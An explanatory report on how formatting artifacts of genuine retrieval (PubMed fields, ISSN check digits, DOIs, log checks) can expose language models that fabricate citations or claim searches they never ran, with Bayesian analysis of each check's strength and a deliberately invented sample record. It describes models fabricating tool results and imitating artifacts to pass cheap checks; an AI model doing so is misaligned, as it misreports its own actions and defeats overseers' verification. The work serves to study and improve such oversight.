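# Formatting artifacts of genuine retrieval as signs of fabricated output

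## What retrieval artifacts are and how they are checked

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time, following statistical patterns fitted to a very large body of writing. It can generate an answer from those patterns alone or with the help of retrieval, in which the software around the model first fetches existing text from a database, a website or a file and adds it to the model's input.

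A retrieval artifact is a feature that a text has because it came from a particular source, such as a copyright notice, a record number, a date stamp or an exact page reference. Fetched text usually has such artifacts. Text that a model makes up often lacks them or has incorrect ones, because it didn't come from a source. Fabrication here means output that a model presents as fetched, or as the result of an action, when it fetched nothing and performed no such action, whether or not there was any intent to deceive.

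The artifacts appeal to people who oversee AI systems because they take seconds to inspect, while tracing every statement back to its source can take hours. But inspecting them only tests appearance. It works as long as fabricated text looks different from retrieved text, and a model that learned to imitate the artifacts would pass while fabricating as much as before. A recurring question is whether the artifacts are a sound basis for oversight or will become unreliable as models improve.

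### Answers from training and answers from a source

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model predicts text well. Whatever the model has absorbed about a subject is stored in those numbers, not in documents it can open. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, uses the common name for this store, parametric memory, and describes web search as a way to rely on it less.

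To search, a model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the request and inserts whatever comes back (the tool result) into the model's input. The model then continues writing with that text available.

Programs exchanged requests and results with databases long before language models existed. In the message *Parsing records off PubMed vs. PubMedCentral*, Peter (2009) describes requesting record 19304878 from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical literature. The reply opened with that number, followed by lines for the record's owner, status and processing dates. A second request, to a sister database, failed and returned an error page stating that no report named "text" could be found. The request had two settings swapped, which put "text" in the slot for the report type, although Peter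 suspected a fault at the database. Like the successful reply, the error message repeated a value from its request.

A reader who sees only the finished answer cannot see whether the model retrieved anything. The model writes out both fetched and generated text, and if it was trained on many PubMed records, it can write "PMID" and eight digits whether or not they correspond to a record. One answer may also combine a title from a search with a page number from parametric memory.

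### Four kinds of artifact

Boilerplate is standard text that a source attaches to every record or page. A program that fetches the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE®PubMed® XML Element Descriptions and their Attributes* gets the banner "An official website of the United States government" before any text about XML. Some boilerplate is used only for a certain period. The Library once cut long abstracts and added the notice "ABSTRACT TRUNCATED AT 250 WORDS". It has since stopped cutting them, so the notice would be out of place under an article from 2020.

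An identifier is a number or code that a registry assigns to one record. PubMed's identifier is the PMID. For example, 26973276 is the PMID of a case report about a heart valve. The National Library of Medicine does not reuse the PMIDs of deleted records. Other identifiers include DOIs, which publishers register for individual articles, and court docket numbers.

Metadata are facts about a document, such as its author, date, venue and file type, rather than its content. In the exported record of that case report, the line "DCOM- 20160802" means that the Library finished processing it on 2 August 2016.

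A pinpoint is a reference to an exact place in a document. One of the Library's examples is "925; author reply 925-6", which refers to a letter on page 925 of a journal and a reply that starts on the same page.

All of these artifacts are specific to a particular source, not to the document itself. The Virtual Health Library, a separate search site, shows the same case report with the identifier "mdl-26973276" and a warning that the reader's browser does not support JavaScript. A model that fetched the report there would not be expected to return PubMed's field labels, so their absence would not show that the output was fabricated.

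### A genuine record beside an invented one

The file *example_medline_input.txt* holds the case report's whole PubMed record in PubMed's export format, where each line starts with a short label. *Aortic Stenosis in a Patient With Sjogren’s Syndrome* (Kono, Aoyagi and colleagues, 2016) describes surgery to replace the narrowed aortic valve of an elderly patient with an autoimmune disease that dries the mouth and eyes. The record beside this one in the table describes an article that does not exist. No model produced that record, and its errors are deliberate. A real fabrication might contain fewer errors or none.

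| Line | Genuine record | Invented record |
|---|---|---|
| PMID (record number) | 26973276 | 29447299 |
| STAT (status) | MEDLINE | MEDLINE |
| DCOM (processing finished) | 20160802 | 20171102 |
| IS (journal number) | 1349-2365 (Linking) | 1349-2356 (Linking) |
| VI (volume) | 57 | 58 |
| IP (issue) | 2 | 4 |
| DP (date of publication) | 2016 | 2017 Aug |
| TI (title) | Aortic Stenosis in a Patient With Sjogren's Syndrome. | Severe Aortic Stenosis in Two Sisters With Sjogren's Syndrome |
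| PG (pages) | 251-3 | 612-618 |
| AU (author) | Kono M | Morita, H. |
| TA (journal) | Int Heart J | Int Heart J |
| SB (subset) | IM | no such line |
| MHDA (subject headings added) | 2016/08/03 06:00 | 2017/09/12 06:00 |
| SO (source) | Int Heart J. 2016;57(2):251-3. (the DOI and the date of online publication follow) | Int Heart J. 2017 Aug;58(3):612-618. |

Both PMIDs fit the National Library of Medicine's format of one to eight digits with no leading zero. The two records have the same status and journal abbreviation, and the volume, issue and date look ordinary.

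The first error in the invented record is in the journal number, or ISSN. Clarivate's *Medline® Advanced Search Field Tags* notes that the last character of an ISSN is a check character. The check multiplies the first seven digits by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, then adds the products and the check character. The total must be a multiple of 11. For 1349-2365, the products add up to 127, and adding 5 gives 132, which is 12 times 11. The invented record swaps the last two digits, giving 1349-2356. The products then add up to 125, and adding 6 gives 131, which is not a multiple of 11.

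The invented citation breaks the Library's house style in three more ways. Its title has no full stop, which the Library adds to every title that doesn't already end in another mark. It doesn't drop repeated digits from the page range, as the Library does when it writes pages 612 to 618 as "612-8". It also departs from the Library's format for an author's name, which is surname, space and initials, with no comma or full stops.

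The missing subset line takes more knowledge to spot, because genuine records often lack lines too. The first of the four records in Debian's *pubmed_result2.txt*, a test file for biology software, has no issue number. The sample record in *PUBMED*, a documentation page for a small Python package, has neither a completion date nor a subset line, but its status is "In-Data-Review", which means the Library was still processing it. A record with the status "MEDLINE" should have both lines, and the invented record has only the completion date.

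The Library's software builds the source line by joining the journal, date, volume, issue and pages from the record's other fields, so in a genuine export the source line matches them. In the invented record, the issue number is 4 on one line and 3 on another.

The gap between the subject-heading date and the completion date is not a reliable sign of fabrication. In the genuine record, and in all four records in the Debian file, the headings are dated one day after completion. In the invented record, they are dated about seven weeks before completion. But the import program in Karcher's *MEDLINE/nbib* (2014) includes as a test case a genuine record from 1996 in which the headings also come about seven weeks before completion. A rule requiring the one-day gap would therefore reject a real record.

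### Three kinds of fabrication

The simplest kind of fabrication is a source that does not exist, like the article about the two sisters. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) rates this kind the easiest of three levels for an examiner to detect, since searching for the title or DOI usually exposes it.

A real source with altered details is harder to catch, because a search still finds something. Shi and colleagues built their benchmark partly by making such alterations on purpose. They replaced a technical term in a title with a related one, added or removed authors, and swapped given names with family names. They also substituted a similar journal, changed the year, and attached a DOI that did not match.

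Neither classification covers fabricated tool results, such as when a model says it has searched PubMed and prints supposed output although the harness ran no search. Ali and Elawady's highest level instead covers a real, correctly cited paper that does not support the claim. A fabricated tool result can be accurate in every detail. A model could write out the Kono record correctly from parametric memory, and it would still be a fabrication if the model presented it as the result of a search.

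The kinds can overlap. The record of the two sisters describes a source that does not exist. It would also be an invented tool result if a model printed it as the output of a PubMed search.

### Four checks, in order of cost

A **format check** tests whether an artifact is present and correctly formed, without looking anything up. It takes very little computation, and how much it catches depends on how much the programmer knew about the format. Karcher's program, written for the reference manager Zotero, accepts a file as a PubMed export if one of its first few lines begins with the PMID label. The package behind *PUBMED* reads only the first four characters. Both tests were designed to sort files rather than detect fabrication, and the invented record passes both. A stricter program that applied the rules above would reject the record for its ISSN, title, page range, author name, missing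 subset line and mismatched issue. But anyone who corrected those six errors would have a record that passed the stricter program, even though the article doesn't exist.

A **lookup check** tests whether an identifier leads to any real record. It needs a connection to the registry but can be automated. Biopython's *Accessing NCBI's Entrez databases* describes software that sends such queries to PubMed's parent system. The invented record passes this check too, because its PMID, 29447299, is real. The number belongs to the sample record in *PUBMED*, which describes a 2018 study of the hormone oxytocin in the saliva of pregnant women. If the Library had never assigned that number, the lookup would have returned nothing and shown that the record was invented.

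A **match check** compares the record found with the details given. The invented record fails because its title, authors, journal, year and pages all differ from those of the oxytocin study. The genuine one passes because the publisher's page for Kono and colleagues has the same title, four authors, volume (57), issue (2) and two journal numbers.

Even that comparison takes some judgment, which is why a match check takes more work. The publisher gives the pages as "251-253" where PubMed has "251-3", and spells one author's given name "Kei-ichiro" where PubMed has "Kei-Ichiro". A program that required identical characters would report two errors in a correct record. Shi and colleagues therefore require a strict match for academic titles but allow variation in how names appear, and some differences in year and venue when a preprint was later published in a journal. An accurate older copy may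 also differ from today's PubMed record, because publishers have been able to edit most of the citation data in PubMed since October 2016.

A **log check** uses the system's own logs to determine whether the text was fetched. For the invented record, the inspector would search the harness's log for a request to PubMed and the text it returned. If there was no request, the model fabricated the result. If there was a request for 29447299 and it returned the oxytocin study, the search was real and the model replaced what it found. Of the four checks, only this one would detect a flawless recital of the Kono record, because that record has the right format, a PMID that exists and details that match.

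The main difficulty in checking a retrieval log is getting access to it. An operator who keeps complete logs may find searching them quicker than carefully comparing names and page numbers. Someone reading an answer on a chatbot's website usually has no log to search, and Shi and colleagues cite the opacity of retrieval in such systems as a reason to build tools whose evidence an outsider can trace. The log must also come from the harness, because a model can write an account of its searches without having searched at all.

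## Why retrieved text carries artifacts and generated text often lacks them

Retrieved text carries artifacts because several programs handle a record between the database and the reader, and most of them add or change something by fixed rules. A language model will produce the same artifacts only if it has learned to predict them at that point in a text.

### From the database to the reader

A database stores a record as separate fields, such as title, pages and date, rather than as a page of text. Some fields, like the Kono record's number and processing date, matter mainly to the people who run the database. Someone describing the patient's heart valve operation would have no reason to mention them.

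A display template then turns the fields into readable text by printing labels in a fixed order. It may repeat a value, as PubMed's does in the source line. Other systems use different templates and often different identifiers for the same thing. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) gives the example of a temperature sensor on a factory line. The sensor is TT-4201 to process engineers, %IW64 in the machine's control program, and "ReflowZone4" in the production-tracking system.

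Some services add an export stamp, such as the download date or the page address. If a text exceeds a length limit, the software automatically cuts it, sometimes mid-sentence and sometimes with a notice like the Library's old one about 250 words. When a field is empty, some templates print the label with nothing after it, and others skip the line. A person inventing a record might want to fill the gap.

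Optical character recognition software, which converts images of scanned pages into text, can misread "rn" as "m" or put a page header in the middle of a sentence. These errors depend on the print and the scan, so two scans of the same page can produce different errors.

### How training data loses its boilerplate

When a model generates text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software running the model then picks one, usually a likely one. The probabilities depend on the training text, so if articles in that text seldom ended with a download stamp, the model will seldom write one.

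Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots, and developers clean it before use. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team made a dataset of five trillion tokens from the archive. They worked from each page's raw code, because the archive's plain-text versions still contained navigation menus and advertisements. An extraction program kept the main text and left out menus, headers and footers. The team then deleted all web addresses and stray lines such as "3 likes", and dropped any page where such lines made up more than 5% of the text. Next they removed near-identical pages, including licences that differed only in the names. Finally they cut any passage of more than 50 tokens that exactly matched another, which caught disclaimers and notices. The whole process removed nearly 90% of the original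 documents, many of them because they weren't in English.

FineWeb, a later dataset of 15 trillion tokens, has filters that bear more directly on database records. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, dropped lines that mentioned JavaScript, which would have removed the Virtual Health Library's warning about browsers. They also dropped any page on which at least 67% of the lines were shorter than 30 characters. They were trying to remove low-quality pages, but many database records also consist mostly of short lines. In PubMed's export format, 12 of the 14 lines (86%) of the Kono record in the table above are that short, all except the title and the source line. A page consisting of those 14 lines alone would fail the filter, but a page that also included a long abstract might pass.

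More recent developers do much the same. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes cutting repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, which removed 14% of the remaining web text. The developers also removed web references from the academic PDFs they collected and discarded any PDF that was more than 20% numbers. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) lists copyright notices among the repeated text its developers removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model released in November 2026, still lists removing duplicates as a step in preparing the data.

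Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages before training. *RePro* (2025) prompts a model to paraphrase each page, keeping the facts and technical terms but deleting website headers, navigation bars, unrelated links and generic footers. One method in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) prompts for clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a rewritten dataset of 486 billion tokens, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes using rewritten text in preparing the data for a production model. Training on such text exposes a model to the facts of a page without most of the page's artifacts.

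Training after this stage probably has the same effect. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, notes that training on human feedback can reward confident, well-formed answers and penalise "I don't know". Raters would presumably also mark down a stray menu or a cut-off sentence, although Niimi did not measure this.

### Why identifiers are hard to generate

Boilerplate can be identical on a million pages, but every record has its own identifier, which usually can't be predicted from anything else about the record. Tremor, for example, is HP:0001337 in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of signs of disease, and the nucleus is GO:0005634 in the Gene Ontology, which includes a list of cell parts. Gene symbols are easier to predict because they resemble the names they stand for, as TP53 resembles "tumor protein p53". Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi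 tested how much this matters in *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the right gene symbol for 95.3% of proteins, but the right code for 35.6% of the Gene Ontology terms and only 8.8% of the phenotype terms.

The team then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 pairs from each list. On pairs outside the training set, it improved noticeably only for gene symbols. The symbols followed a pattern the model could learn, while it had to memorise each of the other codes separately.

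A model can memorise a code only if the code appears in its training data, where codes are much rarer than names. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) counted both in PubMed Central, an archive of full biomedical articles, and found that the average phenotype term appeared 30,903 times and its code 1.1 times. A model could therefore learn a lot about tremor without seeing its code. For phenotype terms that nobody had used to annotate a disease, only 0.3% of the generated codes were right.

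A model that hasn't memorised a code can still write a plausible one. Chethan asked an agent built on Qwen3-32B about defects at a factory's bonding station, and the agent searched the database for "BOND-1". The station's real code was S4, because it was the fourth in a line of six. No station was called BOND-1, so the search found nothing and the agent reported that there were no defects. In a test with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. The figure fell to zero when the software made the model choose from a list of real identifiers.

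### Facts that appear once in the training data

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect such inventions. Its main example is birthdays, which are as arbitrary as record numbers. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in a day-and-month format and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, all in the requested format.

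The argument starts from a method, dating back to Alan Turing, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list. The estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is 20 in 100. Similarly, if a fifth of the training examples give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in the data, about a fifth of later birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the data. For those people the model can only guess, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It could avoid the error by saying "I don't know", but a model that imitates its training text will say so only about as often as the phrase appears in that text.

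Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m

Here s is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, W is the number of possible wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, m, is the miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies in a particular test. The model's error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, minus corrections that are small when there are many possible answers, plenty of data and good calibration.

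If 20 million of 100 million training examples give a birthday that occurs nowhere else, then s is 20%. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point, and the third subtracts about one and a half. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With only one million examples and the same s, the lower bound would fall below 8%, so the bound is much weaker for small datasets.

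The same reasoning applies to record numbers if many of them occur only once in the training data. It works less well for paper titles. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests that few titles occur only once, so there would be no statistical reason for models to invent them. Models invent titles anyway, so there must be another cause, such as a model being too small to store everything it has seen. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training data is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

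The limit also applies only to a base model, one that has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues stress that these errors are avoidable, since a program could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know". They attribute continued guessing to how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing on them. The same incentive would favour guessing an eight-digit PMID over leaving it blank.

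### What models do memorise

Models reproduce some training text exactly. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some were long random identifiers that appeared in only one training document, though repeatedly within it. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work by the same group, which found that larger models memorise more and that repetition makes memorisation more likely.

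Removing duplicates reduces the repetition but doesn't end it. *Olmo 3* kept at least one copy of every repeated string. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which barely improved the resulting models. They settled on removing them within each snapshot separately, so a page that appeared in every snapshot could survive 96 times. Common notices and field labels are therefore among the easiest artifacts for a model to reproduce, and later training can teach it to imitate them deliberately.

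A model can likewise learn the form of a reference without learning the references themselves. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) collected 17,443 references from four models without retrieval. The references had properly formed fields, but automated searches of two scholarly databases never confirmed more than 47.5% of a model's references in any test. When asked for papers from particular years, the models almost always kept to those years, so a format check on the dates would have found almost nothing wrong. Yet the confirmed share for Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, fell from 38.1% to 11.9%.

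Very small models sometimes generate references that have little besides the form of a citation. Smith and colleagues found that 236 references generated by Qwen3 8B had only 62 different first-author surnames, and that "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics they asked about.

### Correct details without retrieval

A famous paper can appear in so many reference lists that a model memorises its details. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for 100 computer science references without letting it search. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. One of the correct ones was "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models", a paper with almost 29,000 citations, for which the model gave the right volume (33) and pages (6840–6851) from memory.

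Near-perfect records became common from about 1,250 citations upwards. Niimi describes recall above that level as nearly deterministic, which seems too strong, because the model also made errors on some more famous papers. It got the year, journal, volume and pages wrong for a paper on retrieval with 12,218 citations. Titles and first authors became reliable first as citations increased, while journal names improved only at around 1,000 citations. Volumes and pages remained unreliable even for famous papers. Among the partly wrong records, the accuracy of the year was almost unrelated to citations, perhaps because the model estimated the year from when the topic was popular.

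Models can also recall arbitrary identifiers. GPT-4o got 35.6% of Gene Ontology codes right from its parameters, without a search. A model may similarly recall a famous paper's DOI, which looks arbitrary but recurs in reference lists.

Larger models can recall a wider range of papers. Smith and colleagues gave 38 models the same 24 topics and checked 8,913 references. Among the references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 50 times as many parameters, the median was 806. Obscure subjects remained difficult. The largest model they tested with a known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a subject on which they found only 32 works. They estimated that reaching 0.90 there would take roughly 30 times as many parameters. So larger models will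 give more correct details from memory, but mostly for widely cited papers.

### Retrieved text that loses its artifacts

The opposite error occurs when a model paraphrases a source it retrieved. Suppose a model fetches the Kono record and writes, "A 2016 case report describes valve surgery in an elderly patient with Sjogren's syndrome." The statement is accurate and the search took place, but the paraphrase omits the PMID, field labels, processing dates and page numbers. A format check that looks for these would wrongly count their absence against the answer, and a lookup check would have no identifier to look up. A match check might still find the article from the description.

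This can easily happen in ordinary use, because a request for a short summary is much like the prompt in *RePro*. The model may also never have received the artifacts. If the harness passes web pages through an extraction program like the one used for RefinedWeb, the program removes the menus and footers before the text reaches the model.

Smaller edits can have a similar effect. A model might correct a scanning error, expand "251-3" to "251–253", or leave out a label with nothing after it. Each change makes the text easier to read and removes a sign that it came from a database.

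## How much evidence an artifact gives

Retrieved text sometimes lacks artifacts too, so a missing artifact is evidence of fabrication only to the extent that fabricated text lacks it more often than retrieved text does.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the output is fabricated than if it is genuine:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if fabricated) / P(observation, if genuine)

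An observation is evidence of fabrication if its ratio is above 1 and evidence against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way.

The ratio alone doesn't give the probability that an output is fabricated, because that also depends on how common fabrication was to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

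odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Here is an illustrative example with made-up numbers. Suppose one output in ten is fabricated, and an artifact is missing from 90% of fabricated outputs and 30% of genuine ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the counts would be:

| | Artifact missing | Artifact present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 270 | 630 | 900 |
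| All | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The odds of fabrication start at 1 to 9. If the artifact is absent, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. This matches the table, where 90 of the 360 outputs without the artifact are fabricated. If the artifact is present, the ratio is 10/70, or one seventh, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 1.6% (10 of 640).

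So most of the outputs without the artifact are still genuine. The artifact's presence is stronger evidence than its absence, but it also weakens first when models start imitating the artifact. If the 90% drops only to 80%, the probability of fabrication is still 23% when the artifact is absent, but doubles to 3.1% when it is present. If imitation lowers the 90% to 30%, both ratios are 1 and both probabilities return to 10%.

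The starting rate of fabrication can matter more than the artifact. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 9,012 references in survey papers about AI and identified 13, or 0.144%, that described no real publication. At that rate, a ratio of 3 raises the probability of fabrication to only 0.43%, so an inspector would have to check about 230 references that lack the artifact to find one fabrication. If half of all outputs were fabricated, the same ratio would raise the probability to 75%.

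### Check digits

Some identifiers end in a digit calculated from the others, like the ISSN that gave away the invented PubMed record. The purpose of a check digit is to catch typing mistakes. For the ISBN 978-0-306-40615-7, the calculation multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results:

9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 = 93

The last digit is whatever brings the total up to a multiple of ten, which here is 7.

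Suppose a model makes up ISBNs with random final digits, so one in ten passes the check-digit test, and 1% of genuine ISBNs fail because someone mistyped them. A made-up ISBN is then 90 times as likely to fail as a genuine one. If the probability of fabrication was 10% before the test, a failure raises it to 91% and a pass lowers it to about 1.1%.

The check-digit calculation is easy, and if a model can do it, the ISBNs it fabricates will always pass the check. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1. A failure would be a sign that the ISBN is genuine, because only a mistyped genuine ISBN could fail.

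The sum doesn't even catch every typing mistake. Swapping the neighbouring 6 and 1 in this ISBN gives 978-0-306-40165-7, whose total is 83, so the check digit is still 7. The method misses any swap of neighbouring digits that differ by 5. The ISSN calculation catches any swap of two different neighbouring digits, including the one in the invented record.

Many identifiers, including PMIDs, have no check digit. The DOI Foundation's *Considerations about the Use of Check Digits in DOI Names* explains that the DOI system omits them on purpose. This lets organisations turn their existing codes into DOIs unchanged and avoids a calculation each time someone follows a DOI. Registrants may still add their own. For example, *DOI registration*, from the science blog archive Rogue Scholar, describes DOIs made of eight random characters and a two-digit checksum. A random pair of digits would match the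 checksum one time in a hundred.

### Dense and sparse identifier ranges

How much a lookup check is worth depends on how many of the possible identifiers are in use.

PubMed's identifiers are densely packed. According to the University of Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*, PubMed assigns them in sequence, which leaves few gaps. The preview of a dataset made from PubMed's 2026 files and hosted on Hugging Face shows 100 records numbered between 41610167 and 41610285. That range contains 119 numbers, so at least 84% of them are in use. The real share is probably higher, because the dataset covers only records with abstracts. PubMed as a whole had more than 40 million records in March 2025.

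Nearly two thirds of eight-digit numbers are above 41.6 million and match no record, but a model imitating the PMIDs in its training data would seldom write one that high. Almost any guess in the familiar range leads to a real article, as the invented record's number did. If 84% of invented PMIDs lead to a record and all genuine ones do, a successful lookup lowers the probability of fabrication only from 10% to 8.5%. A failed lookup is much more informative, because a genuine PMID rarely fails unless someone has copied it wrongly.

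DOIs are much sparser. Each has a prefix that identifies the registrant and a suffix the registrant chooses. Crossref (2026), the main registry for journal articles, had 186,111,312 records and 35,562 prefixes on 25 July 2026, or about 5,200 records per prefix. DataCite (2026), which registers many DOIs for research data, passed 100 million DOIs in 2025, when its members added over 36 million.

Far more DOI suffixes are possible than are registered. DataCite's *DOI Basics* recommends 6 to 10 characters chosen from 26 letters, ten digits and the hyphen. Six characters allow about 2.6 billion suffixes under each prefix. If an average Crossref prefix used random suffixes of that length, a guess would hit a real record about once in 490,000 attempts. Rogue Scholar uses eight characters from an alphabet of 32, which allows about 1.1 trillion combinations.

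Real DOIs are sometimes easier to predict. Crossref's *Constructing your DOIs* recommends random suffixes, partly to discourage prediction, and advises against including page numbers or dates. *Opaque DOIs considered harmful*, a post on Crossref's forum, objects to this advice because recognisable details make it easier to match cited literature to DOIs. Those details would also make it easier for a model to guess a DOI that exists.

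The preprint server arXiv numbers papers in order within each month, so a made-up identifier can easily match a real paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of fabricated references in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes one whose valid arXiv number leads to a real paper with a completely different title and authors. Lawyers have submitted invented court opinions whose docket numbers belonged to other cases.

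A failed DOI lookup is strong evidence of fabrication but not proof. In April 2026, Crossref found a match for 93% of the DOIs that users looked up. Some of the other 7% were presumably mistyped or registered elsewhere, for instance with DataCite. Even if all of that 7% were genuine and every invented DOI failed, a failed lookup would have a likelihood ratio of about 14 and would raise the probability of fabrication from 10% to about 61%.

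### Why a match check is stronger

A blind guess is far less likely to pass a match check. In a database of N records, a guess that hits a record has about a 1/N chance of hitting the right one, or roughly 1 in 40 million for PubMed. If the article doesn't exist, there is no right record to find.

The next table compares how well each check catches blind guesses, assuming that the probability of fabrication is 10% before the check and that genuine identifiers always pass.

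| Check | Chance that a blind guess passes | Probability of fabrication after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| PMID lookup | at least 84% | at least 8.5% |
| ISBN check digit | 10% | 1.1% |
| DOI lookup, random six-character suffix | 1 in 490,000 | about 1 in 4.4 million |
| PMID match | 1 in 40 million | about 1 in 360 million |

The last row applies only if the comparison is thorough enough to single out one record. Comparing just the year would give much weaker evidence, because PubMed adds about a million records a year. Since PMIDs are sequential, a model that picks a number from roughly the right range will also often get roughly the right year. For example, the invented record was dated 2017, and its PMID belonged to a study from 2018.

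Titles are far more distinctive, but one correct detail doesn't guarantee that the others are correct. Of the 13 fabrications in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, nine were chimeras, which combine real and invented parts. One cited a paper called CodeMixBench under its correct preprint number, but with an altered title and two extra authors. Another gave the correct number for Self-Refine but invented the whole author list. A program that compared only part of the title might have accepted both.

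Blind guessing wouldn't produce the right preprint numbers, so these must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a model's memory or another reference list. The 1/N figure doesn't cover such cases. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 got 15 of 100 references completely right without searching. If 15% of fabricated outputs passed a match check for this reason, a pass would lower the probability of fabrication from 10% to about 1.6%. That is no better than the result from the artifact's presence in the first example, and far from 1 in 360 million.

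### Artifacts that come from one template

Bayes' rule can be applied to several observations in turn, with the odds after one becoming the odds before the next. The ratios of missing artifacts can be multiplied together only if the artifacts occur independently of one another, both within genuine output and within fabricated output. If they do, three missing artifacts with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 27 and raise the probability of fabrication from 10% to 75%.

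That is correct only if the artifacts go missing independently of one another, both among fabricated outputs and among genuine ones. In general, the second ratio has to take the first observation into account:

ratio(A and B) = ratio(A) × ratio(B, given A)

PubMed's export template prints the record number, status and processing dates together, so a model usually reproduces all three when it copies the export and drops all three when it paraphrases. If they always appear or disappear together, then when the first is missing, the other two will be missing too, whether or not the output is genuine. The other two therefore have likelihood ratios of 1, and the probability of fabrication stays at 25%.

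Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose 20% of genuine outputs are paraphrases with no artifacts, and each artifact is independently missing from an eighth of the rest. Suppose also that 80% of fabrications have no artifacts, and each artifact is independently missing from half of the rest. Each artifact is still missing from 30% of genuine outputs and 90% of fabricated ones, but all three are missing from about 20% and 82.5% respectively. The combined ratio is about 4.1 rather than 27, and the probability of fabrication is 31% rather than 75%.

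The same mistake can make an output look more reliable than it is. If three artifacts are present, multiplying their ratios would put the probability of fabrication at about 1 in 3,000. But if a model that has learned the template always prints all three, the correct figure is still 1 in 64.

The three breaches of house style in the invented PubMed record could all have happened because the writer didn't know the Library's rules, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence. The failed ISSN checksum has a different cause, so it adds further evidence. Instead of multiplying the likelihood ratios of individual artifacts, it is safer to treat everything from one template as a single observation and measure its ratio on outputs whose origin is known from the harness's logs.

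### When a cheap check is worth running

A weak check can still help an inspector decide which outputs to put through a stronger one. Suppose the stronger check takes ten minutes and never makes a mistake. Checking all 1,000 outputs from the first example would take about 167 hours and find all 100 fabrications. Checking only the 360 outputs without the artifact would take 60 hours and find 90. Checking 360 outputs picked at random would find only about 36.

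Whether missing the ten fabrications is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed fabrication does. The stronger check is worth running on an output if the probability of fabrication, multiplied by the harm of missing one, is greater than the burden of running the check. For outputs without the artifact, the probability is 1 in 4, so missing a fabrication has to be more than four times as bad as running the check. For outputs with the artifact, it has to be more than 64 times as bad.

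If the quick check takes almost no time, it is therefore worth running when a missed fabrication would waste between 4 and 64 times as much time as the stronger check takes. If the stronger check takes ten minutes, that range is 40 minutes to about 11 hours. Below that range it makes sense to check nothing, and above it to run the stronger check on everything. In a legal filing or a drug-safety review, a missed fabrication could easily waste more than 11 hours of work.

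This range narrows as fabricated outputs imitate the artifact more often. Once the artifact is missing from 30% of both genuine and fabricated outputs, an output has a 1 in 10 chance of being fabricated whether or not it has the artifact, so sorting by the artifact is no better than choosing at random. An inspector can watch for this by running the stronger check on some of the outputs that have the artifact. In a sample of 64, about one should be fabricated at first, and about six if imitation is complete.

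Shi and colleagues' reference checker works in stages, from fastest to slowest. It first compares a reference with those it has already verified and accepts a close enough match. If it finds none, it searches the web, and if that is inconclusive, it runs a slower search of scholarly databases. Only the last stage can reject a reference, so the earlier stages can't wrongly reject a genuine one, but they could wrongly accept a fabricated one, for example if it differed from a verified reference by a single word.

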